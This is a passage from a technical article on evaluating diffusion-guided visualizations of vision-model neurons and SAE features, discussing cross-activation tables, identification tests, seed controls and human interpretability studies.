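| Sand B | 80 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 | 100 | 95 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog-or-car | 4 | 3 | 50 | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| Lace | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Wing | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| No unit (unguided) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The images for the two sand units look alike because the units are similar. Each unit responds strongly to the other's images and hardly at all to unguided samples.

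The dog-or-car unit responds to nearly all the images made for the dog unit, but the dog unit's average response to images made for the dog-or-car unit is only 50. The activations on single images would explain the difference, since the dog unit responds fully to the half of those images that show dogs and not at all to the half that show cars.

The lace and wing units barely respond to any images, including their own. The rows for their images are almost the same as the row for unguided samples, so the generator has overridden the guidance from these units.

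In an identification test, a person or a program sees a visualization and picks the unit it belongs to from K candidates, each represented by natural exemplars. A random guess is right 1/K of the time, which is 25% for four units and 1% for 100.

Suppose a person takes this test with the six invented units, and the unguided samples mostly show ordinary rooms. The person can't tell the two sand units apart, so they get half of those images right. They assign every dog picture to the dog unit, because all of that unit's images show dogs and only half of the dog-or-car unit's do. They therefore get all of the dog unit's images right, but only the half of the dog-or-car unit's images that show cars. The images made for the lace and wing units show rooms without lace, wings, sand, dogs or cars. The person can rule out the other four units but has to guess between lace and wing, and is right half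 the time.

Overall accuracy is 58%, compared with 17% for guessing among all six, even though a third of the images contain no information about their units. The person is equally accurate on the sand images and the rooms, so accuracy alone can't distinguish similar units from overridden ones. The cross-activation table can, because the sand units have high values where the lace and wing units have low ones.

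Repeating the identification test with real photographs would also distinguish the two cases. If we showed the person new photographs that strongly activate each unit, the sand units would still be hard to tell apart, but the lace and wing photographs would be easy to match to their units. That would mean the errors on the rooms came from the visualizations.

A cross-activation table can also mislead, because guidance sometimes raises a unit's activation through a pattern too faint to see. If the images for all six units showed the same room, each with its own invisible pattern, the table would show perfect separation while people did no better than chance on the identification test. A study therefore needs both the table, to measure whether the vision model distinguishes the images, and the identification test, to measure whether viewers do.

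Both tests also require the same seeds for every unit, and the same prompt if the generator takes text. If each unit had its own prompt, a viewer could match images to units by recognizing what the prompt added. A test with randomly chosen candidate units will give much higher accuracy than a test with units that respond to similar things, because most people can tell a wing from a tennis ball.

### Groups of similar neurons

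In a small cross-activation test, Augustin and colleagues found that each of the four "water" neurons mentioned earlier responded strongly only to its own DiG-IN images.

The strong responses are expected because the method optimizes for them, so the weak ones are more informative. All the images show some kind of water, so if water alone excited these neurons, each would have responded strongly to every image. Each neuron must need something more specific. The images suggest a particular type of water, though a faint pattern could produce the same activations.

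The starting prompt probably doesn't explain the separation. For two of the paper's water neurons, numbers 494 and 798, the method chose the same prompt, "water", so the differences between their images must have come from the optimization or the starting noise. Noise alone would not make each neuron respond more strongly to its own images.

The paper also shows groups of neurons for red sand and for leaves. Neuron 292's images show piles of reddish sand, while neuron 424's show larger chunks. The leaf neurons' images show yellow leaves on the ground, dried and withered leaves, or green leaves in bushes. For these groups, the paper describes how the images differ, but not how each neuron responds to the others' images. The captions also make the differences easier to see, so a viewer sorting unlabelled images from neurons 292 and 424 might find them much harder to tell apart.

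Augustin and colleagues chose all of these groups as illustrations. The examples show that diffusion guidance can separate closely related neurons, but not how often it does. The method is also meant to show one concept per neuron rather than everything that excites it. If a neuron responded to both breaking waves and wet glass, its images might show only waves, and it would look more distinct from a wet-glass neuron than it is.

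Natural exemplars can also fail to separate similar units. Gu and colleagues show two SAE features that activate on nearly identical images, in the same regions. When they changed each feature's strength and decoded the result, they found that one feature concerned whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was. Even perfect visualizations would seem to fail an identification test that represented these two features by their top exemplars.

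Such features are easier to distinguish when viewers also see images that hardly activate a unit. In the paired test on bird photographs described earlier, adding images with low activations to the top exemplars raised the AI model's accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%. Adding decoded images with the feature turned down and up raised it to 74.8%. On ImageNet, however, the decoded images lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. They seem to help most when the features differ in fine detail. An identification test could likewise show, for each candidate, photographs that hardly activate it alongside ones that do.

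### Agreement within a unit and separation between units

The pilot mentioned earlier provides the broadest evidence on units that have no stable image. Zhou and colleagues compared 100 random neurons with 100 random SAE features of DINOv3. GPT-5.4, the only rater, scored from 1 to 4 how clearly each unit's four EnergyDPS images shared a concept.

| Units | Mean score | Share above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
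| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| SAE features | 2.90 | 74% |

The rater gave whole-number scores, so a unit passed the threshold of 2.5 if it scored 3 (reasonably visible) or 4 (very clear). With 100 units of each type, a gap of 46 percentage points is far too large to come from the random choice of units, but it could partly reflect the preferences of a single AI rater. Zhou and colleagues also observed that images for one neuron often emphasized different textures or fragments of objects.

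These scores measure agreement among the images of one unit and don't directly measure differences between units. If guidance turned every unit's images into tennis balls, each set of four would share an obvious concept and score 4, but people could match images to units only by guessing. Images of a unit that responds to either dogs or cars would score poorly because they share no concept, but people could match them easily if no other candidate responded to dogs or cars.

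The scores are still some evidence against the simplest form of prior dominance, in which guidance has no effect. The generator was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and took no prompt, so four unguided samples would usually show unrelated subjects, and most sets would have scored 1 or 2. Instead, the four images shared a subject or texture for 74% of the SAE features.

The shared content could come from the unit or from an effect of guidance that is the same for all units, such as a repeated texture. A shuffled control would distinguish the two. We could build new sets of four images, each image from a different feature, and give them to the same rater. If the shuffled sets also scored about 2.90, the shared content would not depend on the individual features. If they scored close to 1, the original scores would be good evidence of separation.

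The descriptions from the blinded comparison of methods would allow a similar check. They varied least for EnergyDPS, which could mean either that its images are informative or that every feature produces the same beach image. Comparing this variance with the variance among descriptions of different features would show which is the case.

### The same seed for every unit

Reusing one seed for many units shows which content comes from the seed. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the image for channel 5 contained the house-like pattern mentioned earlier. On its own, that image would have suggested that the channel detects buildings, but unrelated channels produced the same house with the same seed.

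The example is limited evidence about classifiers because the channels belong to the diffusion model itself, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and no vision model guided the sampling. The pictures were also only starting images, which the method later optimized, and the researchers compared them by eye. The example does show how convincing a seed's contribution can be. At strengths of 50 and 100, channels 5 and 6 both produced leaf-like shapes, which could come from a similarity between the channels or from the seed again. Testing a second seed would help determine which.

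Images that look alike at one stage can also become distinct later. For two SAE features in the same study, amplification gave mostly plain, greyish images. After optimization, one feature gave coloured strokes from top left to bottom right, and the other gave a human figure. Both results held across several seeds. The diagonal strokes are a particularly good case because the dataset images that activated the feature shared a diagonal composition but no object or texture.

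A full control would vary both the seed and the unit. Suppose we make images for 20 units with the same ten seeds and measure the LPIPS distance between pairs of images. Two averages matter most:

- the distance between images with the same seed but different units
- the distance between images with the same unit but different seeds.

If the first average is much smaller, changing the unit alters the picture less than changing the seed does, as in the earlier example with 10,000 independent numbers. This would suggest prior dominance but not prove it, because LPIPS also measures changes in layout unrelated to the subject. Ten pictures of sand can differ greatly in LPIPS and still be recognizable as sand. An identification test on the same images would show whether viewers can tell units apart by a smaller but consistent difference.

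The seed must fix all the randomness in the process. EnergyDPS starts from noise and adds fresh noise at every denoising step, so both must be the same for every unit. DiG-IN adds no fresh noise, but it adjusts the starting noise during optimization. Two runs with the same seed can therefore end with different noise, which may change some of the layout.

### Larger and newer models

Two large studies with human participants suggest that increasing a model's size doesn't by itself make images of its different units easier to tell apart, though neither study used diffusion-guided images. The images might become easier to tell apart if units in larger models responded to clearer and more distinct things.

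In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine models partly to test the effect of scale. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training data ranged from about 1 million ImageNet photographs to 400 million captioned images from the web. For each model, at least 63 people answered questions about 84 randomly chosen units, and 30 people saw each unit. As in the task described earlier, participants used reference images to pick which of two new photographs activates a unit more.

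With natural photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every model. Neither more parameters nor more training data improved it, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The models' own accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60% to 85%.

The study's other reference images came from gradient ascent without a learned generator. Zimmermann and colleagues made none for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. Among the remaining models, these images tended to be less helpful when the classifier was more accurate. In a slightly harder version of the task, the more strongly activating test photograph came from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy on this version with synthetic images fell almost to chance for both models tested.

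The range of sizes was modest even in 2023, when a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters already existed. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) also demonstrated a weakness in the scoring with a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. Participants still did better than guessing, choosing correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could still rule out the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

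The size of this advantage depends on the model, so the original scores aren't directly comparable. ResNet-50 scored 83% in the 2023 study and the transformer 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer about 26, which reverses their order. The control covered only two of the nine models, so we don't know how the full ranking would change. An identification test has the same problem, as the lace and wing units showed, and needs a similar control with uninformative images.

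Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that gave participants no wrong answer to rule out. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and tested between 500 and 1,300 features from each, choosing features that mattered for the model's predictions on a fixed set of 559 images. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs, and heat maps showing where the feature responded in those photographs.

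In the first task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph. The localizability score is 50 for a spot with average activation and 100 for the spot with the highest. In the second task, participants described the feature in their own words. The paper scores these descriptions for semanticity, which Colin and colleagues have also called nameability. Its two parts are plausibility, which is how well a description matches the active regions of the feature's photographs according to CLIP, and agreement, which is how similar different people's descriptions are. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

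| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The four models in the lower rows are foundation models, which learn from very large image collections and serve many purposes. All of them scored below the supervised ViT-B, which is similar in size and was trained to classify images. Size therefore can't explain the gap, and Colin and colleagues attribute it to how foundation models are trained. The only size comparison is between the two supervised models, where the larger one did better on localizability and agreement and about equally well on plausibility.

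When Colin and colleagues paired people's descriptions with photographs of other features, the average match was 0.19, compared with 0.253 to 0.274 for the correct photographs. The descriptions therefore contained information specific to the feature. A shuffled control would provide the same kind of evidence for EnergyDPS. But the participants saw photographs, heat maps and a synthetic image together, so the result doesn't show what the synthetic image contributed.

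Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, but these features had the lowest localizability and agreement. People can feel that they understand a feature and still be wrong about where it responds. They could make the same mistake with a set of EnergyDPS images, even if they give it a high clarity score.

Colin and colleagues found that models scored higher when their features responded to small, well-defined regions. The rank correlation between this property and localizability was 0.91 across the six models, though six models are too few to establish a general rule. Zimmermann and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern among individual units and found no reliable relationship. The results are compatible because Colin and colleagues compared whole models using SAE features, while Zimmermann and colleagues compared units that may each respond to several things.

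Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared neurons with units found by methods such as SAEs. They found that relying on neurons can hide differences between models, because single neurons mix unrelated concepts more in some models than in others. This may partly explain the flat result from 2023, which came from individual units of the networks rather than SAE features.

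### Extending the test to many units

There seems to be no published large-scale identification test of diffusion-guided images. The closest work is a neuroscience paper, *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025), which describes guiding a diffusion model with a network that predicts brain activity. The researchers made 200 images for each of several groups of brain regions and displayed the five with the highest predicted activation. The content of the images matched the categories that earlier studies had linked to each group, such as bodies for the body-selective areas.

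That comparison, unlike most work on classifiers, had independent evidence of what each region prefers. But choosing five images out of 200 could produce a set that matches a region's known preference even if guidance had little effect. If 2.5% of a generator's unguided samples show a body, 200 samples will contain five on average. Regions with broad preferences, such as faces or bodies, are also much easier to tell apart than neurons for different kinds of water.

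A larger test on a vision model would need little new computation. Making four EnergyDPS images for each of 100 SAE features, as Zhou and colleagues did for their raters, takes about 11 hours on one GPU. Passing an image through DINOv3 and the SAE once gives the activations of all 100 features, so 400 passes would fill a 100-by-100 cross-activation table. Adding a row for unguided samples would identify any features that the generator had overridden.

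The identification test could ask each participant to match one image to one of ten candidate features, so chance accuracy would be 10%. About 400 answers would estimate the average accuracy to within five percentage points. Half of the trials could use random candidates, and the other half could use the features with the highest cross-activations, which are the hardest to distinguish. Participants could also match new photographs to the same candidates, to measure how well people can do without a generator.

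A program could also take the test, for example by using CLIP to compare each image with the candidates' exemplars. It should not use the vision model under study, because that model would also respond to patterns that people can't see. Accuracy for each feature would be more useful than the overall average. An average of 60% could mean that viewers identify every feature fairly often, or that they always identify some features and never the rest.
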